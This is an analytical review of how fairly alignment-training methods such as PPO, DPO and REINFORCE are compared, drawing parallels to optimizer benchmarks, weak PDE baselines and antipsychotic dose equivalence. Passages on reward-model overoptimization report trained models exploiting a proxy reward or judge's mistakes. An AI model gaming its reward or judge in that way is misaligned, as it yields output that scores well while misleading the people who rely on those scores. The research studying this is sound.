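| Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024 | Argued for REINFORCE | Pythia 6.9B on Reddit summaries and HH; Llama 7B on HH | Kept each arm's checkpoint with the highest test reward | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | PPO behind REINFORCE on all three tasks and behind DPO on two |
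| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | Released a PPO training system | Llama 7B models on HH and safety data; Code Llama 7B to 34B on programming | Three improvements to PPO; mainly batch size for DPO | Reward scores, GPT-4 and human judges, program tests | PPO ahead of DPO on every task |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, 2024 | Had released DPO-trained models | Tülu 2 13B on five preference sets | Main settings of both methods, in pilot runs | 11 benchmarks | PPO ahead by 0.7 points on average |
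| Spangher and colleagues, 2025 | First author had helped invent DRO, another of the methods tested | Gemma 2B on Reddit summaries and HH | Three settings at three values each | Win rate over the SFT model, with a 7B model as judge | DPO and REINFORCE near the top, PPO lower |

The 2023 and 2024 results used starting models that are now several generations old, so they are not a sound basis for choosing a method for a current model. They are still useful for seeing how much a trial's conclusion can depend on the comparator.

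### What "PPO" meant each time

Rafailov's team represented PPO in three ways in one paper. The first task was to write positive film reviews with GPT-2 large. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method gained at a given KL divergence. Their sweep of 22 runs across all methods included four KL targets for PPO and four values of β for DPO. They improved an off-the-shelf PPO implementation by normalising its rewards and tuning it further. DPO still earned more reward at every level of KL, even when PPO trained on the true reward. This was probably the strongest PPO comparator of the three, but the task was the least like training an assistant.

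For summarisation, DPO won by the four points given above. The researchers noted that they had not meaningfully tuned DPO's β, so its lead might have been larger with more tuning. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which neither model had trained on, DPO led 36% to 26%.

The DPO paper's dialogue test had no usable PPO arm. The researchers downloaded a public model that others had trained with PPO on the HH data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the base version of Pythia 2.8B. They then used best-of-128 as a "rough proxy" for PPO. In this method, a model writes 128 answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 or better. Best-of-128 may have been harder to beat than the broken PPO model, and replacing that model was more honest than claiming to beat it. But the result doesn't directly show how DPO compares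 with PPO on dialogue.

Ahmadian's team did train PPO on dialogue, and it did very badly. With Llama 7B, PPO's answers beat the preferred answers in the HH data only 32.0% of the time, compared with 55.3% for REINFORCE with a simple baseline, 61.9% for DPO and 64.1% for RLOO, the multi-answer version of REINFORCE that the team favours (here with four answers per prompt). PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, while RLOO's averaged 60.6 and DPO's 104.4. PPO and RLOO trained against the same reward model, so the reward model alone can't explain such short answers, and something in the PPO arm seems to have gone wrong.

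One candidate is a setting called λ, which controls how far PPO relies on its value model. If $V_t$ is the value model's prediction before token $t$, and $R_t$ is any reward that arrives at that token, the advantage estimate is

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Suppose the value model predicts a reward of 2 before a token and 2.5 after it, the finished answer receives a reward of 6, and there is no KL penalty. At λ = 0, the token's advantage is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which depends entirely on the value model's predictions. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is 6 − 2 = 4, which uses the answer's actual reward. The second estimate is noisier, but the value model's mistakes about later tokens don't affect it.

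In the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues, reward fell steadily as λ decreased from 1. They also tested vanilla policy gradient, which works token by token like PPO but with λ at 1 and no clipping. Its win rate on the Llama dialogue task was 52.3%, 20 percentage points higher than PPO's. Clipping had made little difference to learning, so λ is the most likely cause of most of this gap.

Xu's team fixed λ at 1, so their PPO was close to the vanilla policy gradient with clipping added. The two papers are compatible on how to set λ, although they appear to contradict each other about PPO.

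### When retuning reverses the verdict

Xu and colleagues also reported how PPO did before they improved it, which shows how a weaker comparator would have affected their conclusion. To improve it, they rescaled the advantages in each batch, raised the batch size from 64 to 512 answers, and let the reference model slowly follow the model being trained, so that the KL penalty did not keep that model so close to the SFT model. The table gives results for Code Llama 34B on introductory problems from APPS, a set of programming tasks. A problem counts as solved if any of five attempts passes the tests.

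| Training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6 |
| PPO before the changes | 18.0 |
| PPO with rescaled advantages | 38.1 |
| PPO with a larger batch as well | 42.3 |
| PPO with a moving reference model as well | 44.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 |

In iterative DPO, the model writes new programs, the tests label them as correct or incorrect, and training repeats on the new pairs. Iterative DPO lost to the last version of PPO by 10 points but would have beaten the first version by 16. A team that stopped after the first version of PPO could have truthfully published the opposite result.

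Retuning PPO mattered much less on dialogue, where PPO beat DPO even before the changes. On a separate reward model, PPO scored 0.706 before the changes and 0.718 after them, compared with 0.611 for ordinary DPO and 0.678 for iterative DPO.

DPO's results depended heavily on the training setup. With Llama 2 7B on a safety dataset, DPO initially produced safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Starting from a model already trained on safe answers from the same dataset raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and then removing those in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, though the answers became somewhat less helpful. Iterative DPO reached 99.9%, slightly above PPO's 99.5%, but PPO's answers were much more helpful.

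Most of the work Xu and colleagues did on the DPO arm went into its data and starting model. They kept its learning rate at 10⁻⁶ and tried β only between 0.05 and 0.2. The β chosen in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* was 0.01, and Gorbatovski and colleagues later found 0.003 best for DPO in their 8B experiment. Xu's search could not have found values that low, but this doesn't prove that the DPO arm was badly tuned, because the best β varies with the data and the model.

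### A closer match

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* has the most balanced setup of the 2024 papers. Both methods started from the same 13B model and used the same labelled pairs, up to 60,908 from each of five datasets. In pilot runs, the researchers tried learning rates for DPO from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ and β from 0.001 to 0.1, and they searched PPO's main settings too. They did not equalise compute, and PPO used much more of it than DPO.

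PPO had the higher average score on all five datasets, but by only 0.1 to 1.2 points. DPO was better on truthfulness, by 2.5 points on average. PPO's 2.3-point advantage on safety came almost entirely from one dataset, votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website. On that dataset, the safety score fell from 91.8 before training to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods were within a point of each other on safety.

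The choice of dataset affected scores more than the choice of method. DPO's average ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the same five datasets, a spread nine times PPO's average lead. The team had earlier released models trained with DPO, so this result did not favor their previous work.

PPO can also use a larger reward model, an option DPO lacks. Replacing the 13B reward model with a 70B one raised PPO's average on the best dataset from 62.2 to 62.8. A comparison of the losses alone should hold the reward model fixed, but someone choosing a complete recipe would want PPO tested with the best one available.

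### Equal tuning on the wrong settings

Spangher's team, mostly at Google, ran over 3,500 training runs on seventeen methods. They chose each method's settings after long conversations with the methods' developers. Every method had the same 3×3×3 grid of 27 combinations on each of three tasks. No other comparison in the sequence spread effort so evenly across methods. The win rates over the SFT model on the two tasks with a learned reward model were as follows:

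| Method | Summaries (%) | Dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO (online) | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

GRPO is a relative of REINFORCE that, like RLOO, scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several of its own answers. The paper puts all of these methods except PPO in its top group, but on dialogue PPO did slightly better than best-of-N cloning and clearly better than IPO. Each figure comes from 200 prompts and has a standard error of about 3.5 points, not counting variation between training runs, so the small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. PPO's deficit of 10 or 11 points against DPO and REINFORCE is harder to attribute to noise.

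The grid may still have been unfair to PPO. It varied the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and the sampling temperature during training, but not batch size or λ, although Xu's team had found batch size very important on programming tasks and Ahmadian's team had found that λ affects reward. REINFORCE had the same grid but no value model to train and no λ to set. Giving two methods the same number of tuning runs doesn't tune them equally well if one has more parts that can fail.

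The DPO arm was also unusual. It was online, and its best β was zero on two of the three tasks. In the standard DPO loss, β = 0 makes the loss constant, so the model learns nothing. β must therefore have had a different role in this implementation, which makes the result even weaker evidence about ordinary DPO than if online sampling were the only difference.

*Back-to-Basics Revisited*, the workshop version of the study, presents the work as an extension of the paper by Ahmadian's team and of that paper's argument against PPO. This gives readers a reason to examine the PPO arm closely, but it isn't evidence that anyone neglected that arm.

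### Explained and unexplained reversals

Two of the papers have similar enough setups to show which arm caused the disagreement. Ahmadian's and Xu's teams both trained 7B Llama models on the HH data and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The table counts ties in Xu's results as half a win.

| Comparison | DPO (%) | PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | 61.9 | 32.0 |
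| Xu and colleagues | 65.5 | 67.5 |

The DPO results nearly agree, while the PPO results are 35 points apart. The studies used different generations of Llama and different numbers of test prompts, but those differences should have affected DPO as well. The reversal on dialogue therefore comes mainly from the PPO arm. If λ explains the gap between PPO and the vanilla policy gradient, it accounts for about 20 of the 35 points. Xu's other improvements made little difference on this dataset, so they are unlikely to explain the remaining 15. The reward model, learning rate and length of training could each have contributed, and neither team ran the other's version of PPO.

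Another part of the pattern fits the theory that DPO needs preference pairs that cover the answers its model might write. In Rafailov's summarisation test, where DPO did well, the pairs came from a model similar to the one in training. Spangher's DPO arm generated its own pairs during training and also did well. Xu's DPO arm did worst when its starting model had learned from unrelated data, and it improved when the researchers reduced the mismatch between the model and the preference data. On CodeContests, a harder programming set, ordinary DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset and then solved no problems. Mismatched pairs can't be the only problem with programming, though, because iterative DPO trained mostly on the model's own programs, with nearly perfect labels, and still did worse than SFT.

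Model size may matter too. On introductory APPS problems, PPO was 0.6 points worse than SFT at 7B, 2.7 points better at 13B and 5.8 points better at 34B. PPO might therefore have looked better in the Gemma 2B experiments if the model had been larger. But REINFORCE did well at 2B with the same reward model, so size alone doesn't explain why PPO did worse than REINFORCE.

These five comparisons do not show that REINFORCE trains better models than well-tuned PPO does. Only Ahmadian's and Spangher's teams tested both methods, and in both studies there are reasons to doubt that PPO was at its best. The two 2024 papers with a strong PPO arm did not include REINFORCE. REINFORCE is simpler, though, and needs one fewer model in memory, which may be reason enough to use it.

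### Weak baselines for fluid equations

Machine learning has had the same problem in a field where correct answers are easier to check. Engineers use partial differential equations to describe how air, water and other fluids move, and many researchers have trained neural networks to solve these equations faster than standard numerical software. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method at this, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline.

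A fair comparison had to satisfy two rules. The methods had to be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, because standard software can also run much faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer. The standard method also had to be efficient for the equation in question. The reviewers passed a paper whenever they were unsure, so the true number of weak baselines may be higher. They were also experts in the field judging other people's work, and some of their judgments of efficiency are open to dispute.

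They therefore reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The standard method now won seven of them. One network's claimed speed-up fell from about a thousand times to seven times. Another network went from 24 times faster than the standard method to 10 times slower. The ten comparisons came mostly from well-known papers on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

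McGreivy and Hakim point out that ignoring the first rule can lead to the absurd conclusion that a method is much faster than itself. Similarly, in Xu's programming results, PPO with all three improvements beat PPO without them by 26 points, so researchers could have renamed the improved PPO and reported it as a new method that beat PPO by that margin.

### Random selection as a trivial treatment

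A comparator can be very simple and still hard to beat. In online DPO, a judge labels pairs of the model's new answers, and active selection tries to choose the most informative pairs to label. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that first picks the prompts where the model is least certain what to write. From those prompts, it takes the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, which is the reward that DPO's formula assigns to an answer based on the model's own probabilities. The comparator picked pairs at random and used the same number of labels.

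Active selection produced no consistent gain in win rate across four models of up to 7B parameters and several judges, including versions of GPT-5. Each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

Active selection would have looked like a success if it had been compared only with the SFT model. On a harmlessness task with one weak judge, trained models often beat the SFT model more than 90% of the time, however the preference pairs were chosen. Those wins came from online DPO, or from the model's skill at exploiting the judge, and the random arm was needed to show that selection had added nothing.

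The one exception was Gemma 2B trained on the harmlessness task, where random selection lowered the average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge. The variation between runs was larger than this loss because only some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average changed by less than half a point. A more careful method may therefore be worth using for its stability, even if it doesn't raise the win rate. The study tested only one form of active selection, so a different form might do better.

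### Is the best comparator a moving target?

One objection to requiring a strong comparator is that nobody can know which one is strongest. Xu's improved PPO did not exist when Rafailov's team introduced DPO, and another laboratory may publish a better version the week after a paper appears. A small team also can't be expected to master every rival method before proposing its own.

The objection is right about future methods, so a fair rule can reasonably expect researchers to give the comparator only the best treatment they could have found when they fixed the design. Later progress limits how long the result remains useful, but it does not make the original trial unfair. This cutoff does not excuse every omission, however. Xu's first two improvements were already common elsewhere in reinforcement learning, and the third was in the 2022 InstructGPT paper. All three were therefore available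 in 2023, although few people knew how much they mattered for language models.

Researchers can justify their choice of comparator and check how it was delivered. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that each paper include a separate passage explaining the choice of baseline and why it is fair. They also recommend that researchers consult specialists and openly admit where they are unsure. They would reject a paper for ignoring good practice in the comparison, but not because its method lost to the baseline. Spangher's team took the useful further step of consulting the methods' developers.

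To check that the older method is working properly, the team can run it before the main trial on a task where others have published a good score and see whether it comes close. If the comparator can't beat the starting model where it has done so before, its arm is broken and the trial can't show which method is better. Rafailov's team saw this failure with the downloaded dialogue model. Very short answers, like those of Ahmadian's PPO model, are another reason to stop and investigate.

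A team that can't do this work can still publish a narrower claim. "DPO beat PPO as this library ships it" is useful to people who use the library's defaults, and it remains true after someone finds better settings. An abstract that shortens it to "DPO beats PPO" overstates the result. Releasing the comparator's settings, trained model and answers also lets specialists try to improve it without repeating the whole study.

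The objection is partly right, because supporters of a losing method can always say that it would have won with more tuning, and no finite trial can prove them wrong. The most researchers can do is agree beforehand how much tuning each arm will get, which settings it will cover, and when it will stop.

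## Dose equivalence

Two arms can get the same amount of tuning and still receive very different doses. Psychiatrists know this problem because milligrams measure a drug's weight, not its strength. In *Dose Equivalents for Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, Leucht, Samara and colleagues (2014) found the smallest daily dose of each antipsychotic that had worked better than placebo in a trial, which was 2 mg for risperidone, 7.5 mg for olanzapine, 40 mg for ziprasidone and 150 mg for quetiapine. If every patient in a trial got 10 mg a day, those on risperidone would get five times its smallest effective dose, and those on quetiapine would get one-fifteenth of theirs.

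### Converting between drugs

Doses of two drugs are equivalent if they produce the same effect. Ideally, researchers would find equivalent doses by running one very large trial of many drugs, each at many fixed doses. Such a trial is unlikely, so they estimate equivalent doses indirectly.

The minimum effective dose method compares drugs by the ratio of the smallest doses that work. By this method, 1 mg of olanzapine equals 0.27 mg of risperidone or 20 mg of quetiapine. These ratios depend on which doses companies tested and on whether their trials had enough patients to detect a weak effect.

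The mean dose method uses trials in which doctors adjust each patient's dose without knowing which drug the patient is taking. It assumes that the doctors reach the best dose on average. Leucht, Samara and colleagues (2015), in *Dose Equivalents for Second-Generation Antipsychotic Drugs*, applied it to 75 trials with 16,555 patients and found 1 mg of olanzapine equivalent to 0.38 mg of risperidone or 32 mg of quetiapine. But doctors can choose only from the doses a trial allows. Most trials of haloperidol, an older drug, let them go no lower than 4 or 5 mg a day, although many patients may need less. That may be why the mean dose method equates 1 mg of olanzapine with 0.74 mg of haloperidol, while the minimum effective dose method gives 0.53 mg and one expert consensus gave 0.39 mg.

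### The dispute over CATIE

Dose equivalents became publicly debated after CATIE (Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness), which the US National Institute of Mental Health funded to compare the older drug perphenazine with four newer ones. Lieberman, Stroup and colleagues (2005), in *Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Chronic Schizophrenia*, randomised 1,493 patients and recorded how long each stayed on the assigned drug. Patients stayed on olanzapine longest. Its lead was statistically significant over quetiapine and risperidone, but not over perphenazine or ziprasidone after correction for multiple comparisons.

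The drugs came in identical capsules, and doctors prescribed between one and four a day. Each manufacturer had advised on the dose of its own drug. *CATIE's surprises* (Nasrallah, 2006) reports that olanzapine's maker asked for a starting dose of 7.5 mg instead of 5 mg and a maximum of 30 mg a day, although the FDA had approved only 20 mg. The other makers stayed within the approved ranges, and the investigators accepted every recommendation.

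The three "equivalent" columns in the table give the dose of each drug that matches the average olanzapine dose of 20.1 mg. The first two come from the ratios above, and the third lists the figures that Nasrallah described as generally accepted.

| Drug | Capsule (mg) | Average daily dose (mg) | Equivalent, minimum effective dose (mg) | Equivalent, mean dose (mg) | Equivalent, Nasrallah (mg) | Patients who stopped within 18 months (%) |
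|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olanzapine | 7.5 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 64 |
| Risperidone | 1.5 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 6 | 74 |
| Quetiapine | 200 | 543 | 402 | 649 | 800 | 82 |
| Ziprasidone | 40 | 113 | 107 | 159 | 160 | 79 |
| Perphenazine | 8 | 20.8 | – | – | – | 75 |

By Nasrallah's figures, the three newer drugs compared with olanzapine were given at doses 30% to 35% too low to be equivalent. (Nasrallah had research funding from all four makers of the newer drugs, but consulted only for the three whose drugs did worse than olanzapine.) The criticism is most convincing for risperidone, whose dose was too low by every method. Quetiapine's dose was too low by two methods but 35% too high by the minimum effective dose method. If that last method is right, underdosing can't explain why quetiapine did worst.

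Lieberman and colleagues acknowledged that dose could have affected the results, though they wrote that the average doses were generally similar to what American doctors were prescribing at the time. This is true of risperidone (3.8 mg in ordinary practice) and roughly true of ziprasidone (125 mg). But patients in the trial took about 40% more olanzapine and quetiapine than patients in ordinary practice, who averaged 14 mg of olanzapine and 388 mg of quetiapine.

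Doctors in the trial could also raise the dose of a drug that seemed too weak, which should have corrected for a poorly chosen capsule strength. Yet the average was between 2.6 and 2.8 capsules a day for all five drugs. The makers may all have chosen their capsule strengths equally well, but it seems at least as likely that doctors, who couldn't see what they were prescribing, settled on about the same number of capsules for every drug, so the dose depended on how much each capsule contained. Leucht and colleagues thought that the investigators had chosen the dose ranges fairly, but that olanzapine's average dose looked somewhat high and risperidone's somewhat low.

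An unequal dose matters most when one arm is on the steep part of its dose-response curve. *What is Minimally Adequate Treatment of Psychosis*, a review of treatment research, describes a curve that pools 68 trials of 20 antipsychotics. Raising the dose from the equivalent of 1 mg of risperidone to 4 mg quadrupled the benefit over placebo, but the curve began to flatten between 3 and 5 mg. CATIE's 3.9 mg of risperidone is in that range, so another 2 mg might have helped the average patient only a little.

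### The same numerical settings

The closest equivalent to a drug's dose in a training method is its set of hyperparameters. The simplest rule for a fair trial is to give both arms the same learning rate, β, batch size and number of steps. This equalises quantities that are defined the same way for both methods, such as the number of pairs in each update, but not the effect of a hyperparameter that enters the two losses differently, as β usually does.

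SimPO and DPO show how far apart two equal-looking doses can be. DPO multiplies β by the log-probability of the whole answer (relative to the reference model), which is a sum over its tokens. SimPO multiplies β by the average per token:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\,\log \pi(y\mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length. For an answer of 200 tokens, a SimPO β of 2.0 puts a weight of 2.0/200 = 0.01 on the total log-probability. DPO puts the same weight on it at β = 0.01.

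Recent work also uses those two values. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B with several settings of each method. DPO did relatively well at β = 0.01, but its other settings scored much lower on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by a judge model, and some fell below the SFT model. For SimPO, the team held β at 2.0 and varied the margin, SimPO's other main setting. They were introducing a method that adjusts the margin automatically, so they had a reason to emphasise how sensitive the older methods are, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic. A researcher who copied DPO's 0.01 into SimPO would give SimPO about a two-hundredth of its usual dose. ORPO and ASFT, which gained several points once Gorbatovski's team tuned their β, had a milder version of the same problem.

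### The same tuning budget

A second rule gives each arm the same number of tuning runs and lets the researchers choose the best settings for each. Each arm then has the same chance of finding good settings and of scoring well by luck, and luck can raise scores by a surprising amount.

Suppose that every setting of a method is equally good, and that scores vary from run to run by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. A team tries $k$ settings and reports the highest score. On average, that score exceeds the method's true average by 2 times

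$$e_k = k \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a run falls below $z$. The integral adds up the ways in which one of the $k$ runs lands at $z$ and all the others land below it.

| Runs tried | $e_k$ | Expected gain from luck (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 1.49 | 3.0 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
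| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

A team that tries 27 settings for its own method and 3 for the comparator should expect to win by about 2.3 points, even if the two methods are identical. Retraining at the winning settings, with new seeds and new test prompts, would on average reduce that lead to zero. In a real search, some settings are better than others, so part of the gain is genuine and remains after retraining.

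Equal budgets can still mislead when one method's scores vary more between runs. Suppose two methods have the same average score, but one varies by 4 points between runs and the other by 2. With 27 runs each, the more variable method's best run beats its average by 8 points and the other's by 4, so the more variable method appears to win by 4. Someone who can do only one run would gain nothing on average by choosing it. Equal budgets also don't account for how many settings each method needs or how much tuning other people did before the trial. The number of settings may have hurt PPO in the 27-run grids of Spangher's team.

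The best evidence on how unequal tuning affects published results comes from research on optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into changes in a model's parameters. Inventors of new optimizers have often claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that changing only the learning rate in an AdamW baseline used by several earlier papers made training up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for most of the new optimizers.

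For models up to about half a billion parameters, the team then tuned every optimizer by changing one setting at a time until no change helped. After this tuning, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the fastest alternative was only about 1.1 times as fast, although the team extrapolated those settings from smaller models instead of searching again. They also confirmed that copying settings from one optimizer to another is no substitute for tuning each one, since Lion, one of the alternatives, worked best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks parameters during training) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

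These results concern pretraining, so they don't measure the bias in comparisons of alignment training methods, but they show that careful tuning of one arm can remove most of a difference that several research groups had reported. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) had already described a similar case involving LAMB, an optimizer whose inventors had reported that it beat Adam, AdamW's predecessor, on very large batches. At a batch size of 32,768, a tuned Adam reached a loss of 1.277, better than LAMB's 1.342.

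Careful teams can still disagree. Wen's team found that Muon, a newer optimizer, was clearly faster than Mars, another new one, but a separate benchmark that came out at about the same time found the reverse. Wen's team thinks batch size explains most of the disagreement, because the other team did its most thorough tuning with batches of 0.1 million tokens or fewer, while Wen's team never went below 0.4 million.

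### The same compute or the same data

Equal compute means that each arm uses the same number of processor-hours or arithmetic operations. This may be the most relevant kind of equality for a laboratory paying the bill, but the methods use their compute differently. PPO uses much of it to generate new answers, while DPO uses nearly all of it to update the model.

Suppose one PPO run uses as much compute as ten passes through the preference data with DPO. An equal-compute trial could train DPO for ten passes, which would probably overfit and make DPO look bad. It could instead run DPO ten times with different settings, for one pass each, and keep the best run. That is closer to what a sensible user would do, but luck would raise DPO's score by about 3 points at the spread assumed above.

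More compute is also a poor substitute for more data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), reward models trained for four passes over the same comparisons produced no better results than those trained for one. Training for one pass over four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

Equal data means that every arm learns from the same preference pairs. This equalises the information that people or judge models supplied, but not how each method uses it. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports an unusually clean equal-data comparison from Google DeepMind. Both arms used the loss of IPO, a close relative of DPO, and started from the same 770-million-parameter model. The offline arm trained directly on a fixed set of preference pairs. The online arm worked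 like online DPO, and its judge was a preference model trained on those same pairs.

The researchers saved all the pairs from the online run, shuffled them, and trained a new offline arm on them. This arm used the same data as the online arm, but on three of four datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, which consisted of votes from Chatbot Arena, it came close to the online arm. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run, so the entire difference came from the order. Online training shows the model pairs that resemble what it currently writes, and shuffling removes that match.

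The amount of data can change the ranking too. Wen's team found that Muon was the best optimizer at small ratios of data to model size, but that two others overtook it at about 160 tokens per parameter. A trial that gives every method the same amount of data or compute shows how they rank only at that amount.

### The same KL divergence

Researchers can also match the arms by result, comparing models with equal KL divergence from the starting model. This equalises the size of the change in what the models write, whatever settings and compute produced it, but the kind of change may still differ completely.

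Best-of-$n$ sampling, where a reward model picks the best of $n$ answers, makes a convenient yardstick, because its KL divergence has a simple formula. Rank all possible answers to a prompt by reward, and let $u$ be the fraction of the model's answers that score below a given one. For that answer to win, the other $n-1$ must all score lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$, and any of the $n$ could be the winner. Best-of-$n$ therefore makes each answer $n\,u^{n-1}$ times as probable as before. The average of $\log u$ over winning answers is $-1/n$, so

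$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\Big) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ the formula gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.84, for $n = 128$ it gives 3.86, and for $n = 60{,}000$ about 10. It assumes that the model rarely writes the same answer twice. If a model always wrote the same answer, best-of-16 would not change its output, and the true KL divergence would be zero.

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, used KL divergence to draw what amounts to a dose-response curve for training against a reward model. They needed a cheap way of measuring the true outcome, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised language models against the proxies, either by best-of-$n$ or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then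 fell, as the models increasingly exploited the proxy's mistakes. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{PPO}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two formulas and depend on the reward model. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

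For example, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain from best-of-$n$ is 0.75 at a KL divergence of 1, peaks at 1.0 at 4, falls back to 0.75 at 9, and reaches zero at 16. A gain of 0.75 could therefore come from too little optimisation or too much. An experimenter who tested best-of-$n$ only at a KL divergence of 16 would conclude that it does nothing.

The same kind of curve describes methods with no reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's PPO formula also fits DPO and its relatives when the outcome is win rate as judged by GPT-4. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) compared several offline losses and found similar curves, with similar peaks at similar KL divergences. β and the number of steps determined where on the curve a run ended. If two losses share a curve, a gap between them at one fixed β is purely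 a difference in dose.

Tang's team used KL divergence from the SFT model as their main basis for comparison. They plotted each saved model's win rate against it, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model to judge wins. At the same KL divergence, the online arm generally won more often than the offline arm on all four datasets. Its best win rate was also higher on all four, by a wider margin on summarisation and helpfulness than on harmlessness and the Chatbot Arena data.

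The tuning mostly favoured the offline arm. Tang and colleagues ran the online arm at one fixed group of settings, but pooled offline runs across three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths. Pooling should have raised the best offline scores through luck alone, yet they were still lower. However, the online arm's settings came partly from earlier studies that had tuned them extensively on the summarisation task, so the online arm benefited from more tuning on that dataset than its single group of settings suggests. The researchers did not try to equalise compute, and the online arm needs more of it. On balance, this is good evidence that online training makes better use of a given set of preference pairs, at least for small models.

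More recent work still treats KL divergence as a budget. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling (2025)* attributes the offline arm's disadvantage to its penalty for drift, which may not work properly on answers that the current model didn't write. When the penalty fails, the model uses up KL budget without improving.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) connects the budget to the amount of data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$, the best achievable performance grows roughly as

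$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

up to a constant factor. Once $K$ passes the limit that the data set, further drift brings no further gain, and the limit rises only with the logarithm of $M$. Ten times as many comparisons raise $\log M$ by just 2.3. The law fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model very well (R² of 97% to 99%). Those experiments used best-of-$n$ and direct reweighting of the starting model's answers, so the law may fit PPO or DPO less closely. It does imply that two arms at equal KL divergence are not on equal terms if one had far fewer comparisons to learn from.

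### What KL divergence misses

Gao's team warned against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between different algorithms, which Tang's team later did with Gao's setup. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach a similar gold score, and its score also began to fall at a larger KL divergence. At equal KL divergence, best-of-$n$ therefore looks better when the divergence is small, but PPO can look better when it is large because best-of-$n$ has already passed its peak.

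They also gave a general reason. A change unrelated to the reward still adds to the KL divergence, and a small, well-aimed change can matter a great deal while adding almost nothing. If the starting model opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the trained model opens all of them that way, but otherwise writes the same answers, the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6, which is more than best-of-128 produces. If one test prompt in a thousand asks for help with something dangerous, and training raises the chance of compliance on those prompts from 0.1% to 100%, the KL divergence on those prompts is log 1,000, or 6.9, but the average over all prompts is only 0.007.

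The objection is correct, and equal KL divergence can't show that two models have changed equally in any sense a user would care about. It is still useful for finding gross differences in dose. Unlike β, it has the same units for every method, and researchers measure it after training, so it reflects what the settings actually did. If one arm finishes at a KL divergence of 2 and the other at 40, the experimenters should at least check whether either is badly undertrained or overtrained. They also need enough samples to measure it. Tang's team used one answer to each of 256 prompts, which gives a fairly noisy estimate.

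The objection also doesn't affect one finding behind Tang's conclusion, that the online arm had the higher peak on all four datasets. The height of a curve's peak doesn't depend on what the horizontal axis measures. Even if KL divergence were a very bad measure of dose and exaggerated one arm's drift, that arm's curve would stretch sideways but its best score would stay the same.

### Reporting whole curves

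Each way of equalising the dose fails somewhere, so it makes sense to test each method at several doses. The experimenters would train each arm at a range of strengths and plot the outcomes twice, once against KL divergence from the starting model and once against compute. If one method is ahead at every dose on both plots, the comparison is mostly settled. If the curves cross, the experimenters can report where, so that a reader who can tolerate only a small drift from the starting model can choose differently from one who wants the highest score.

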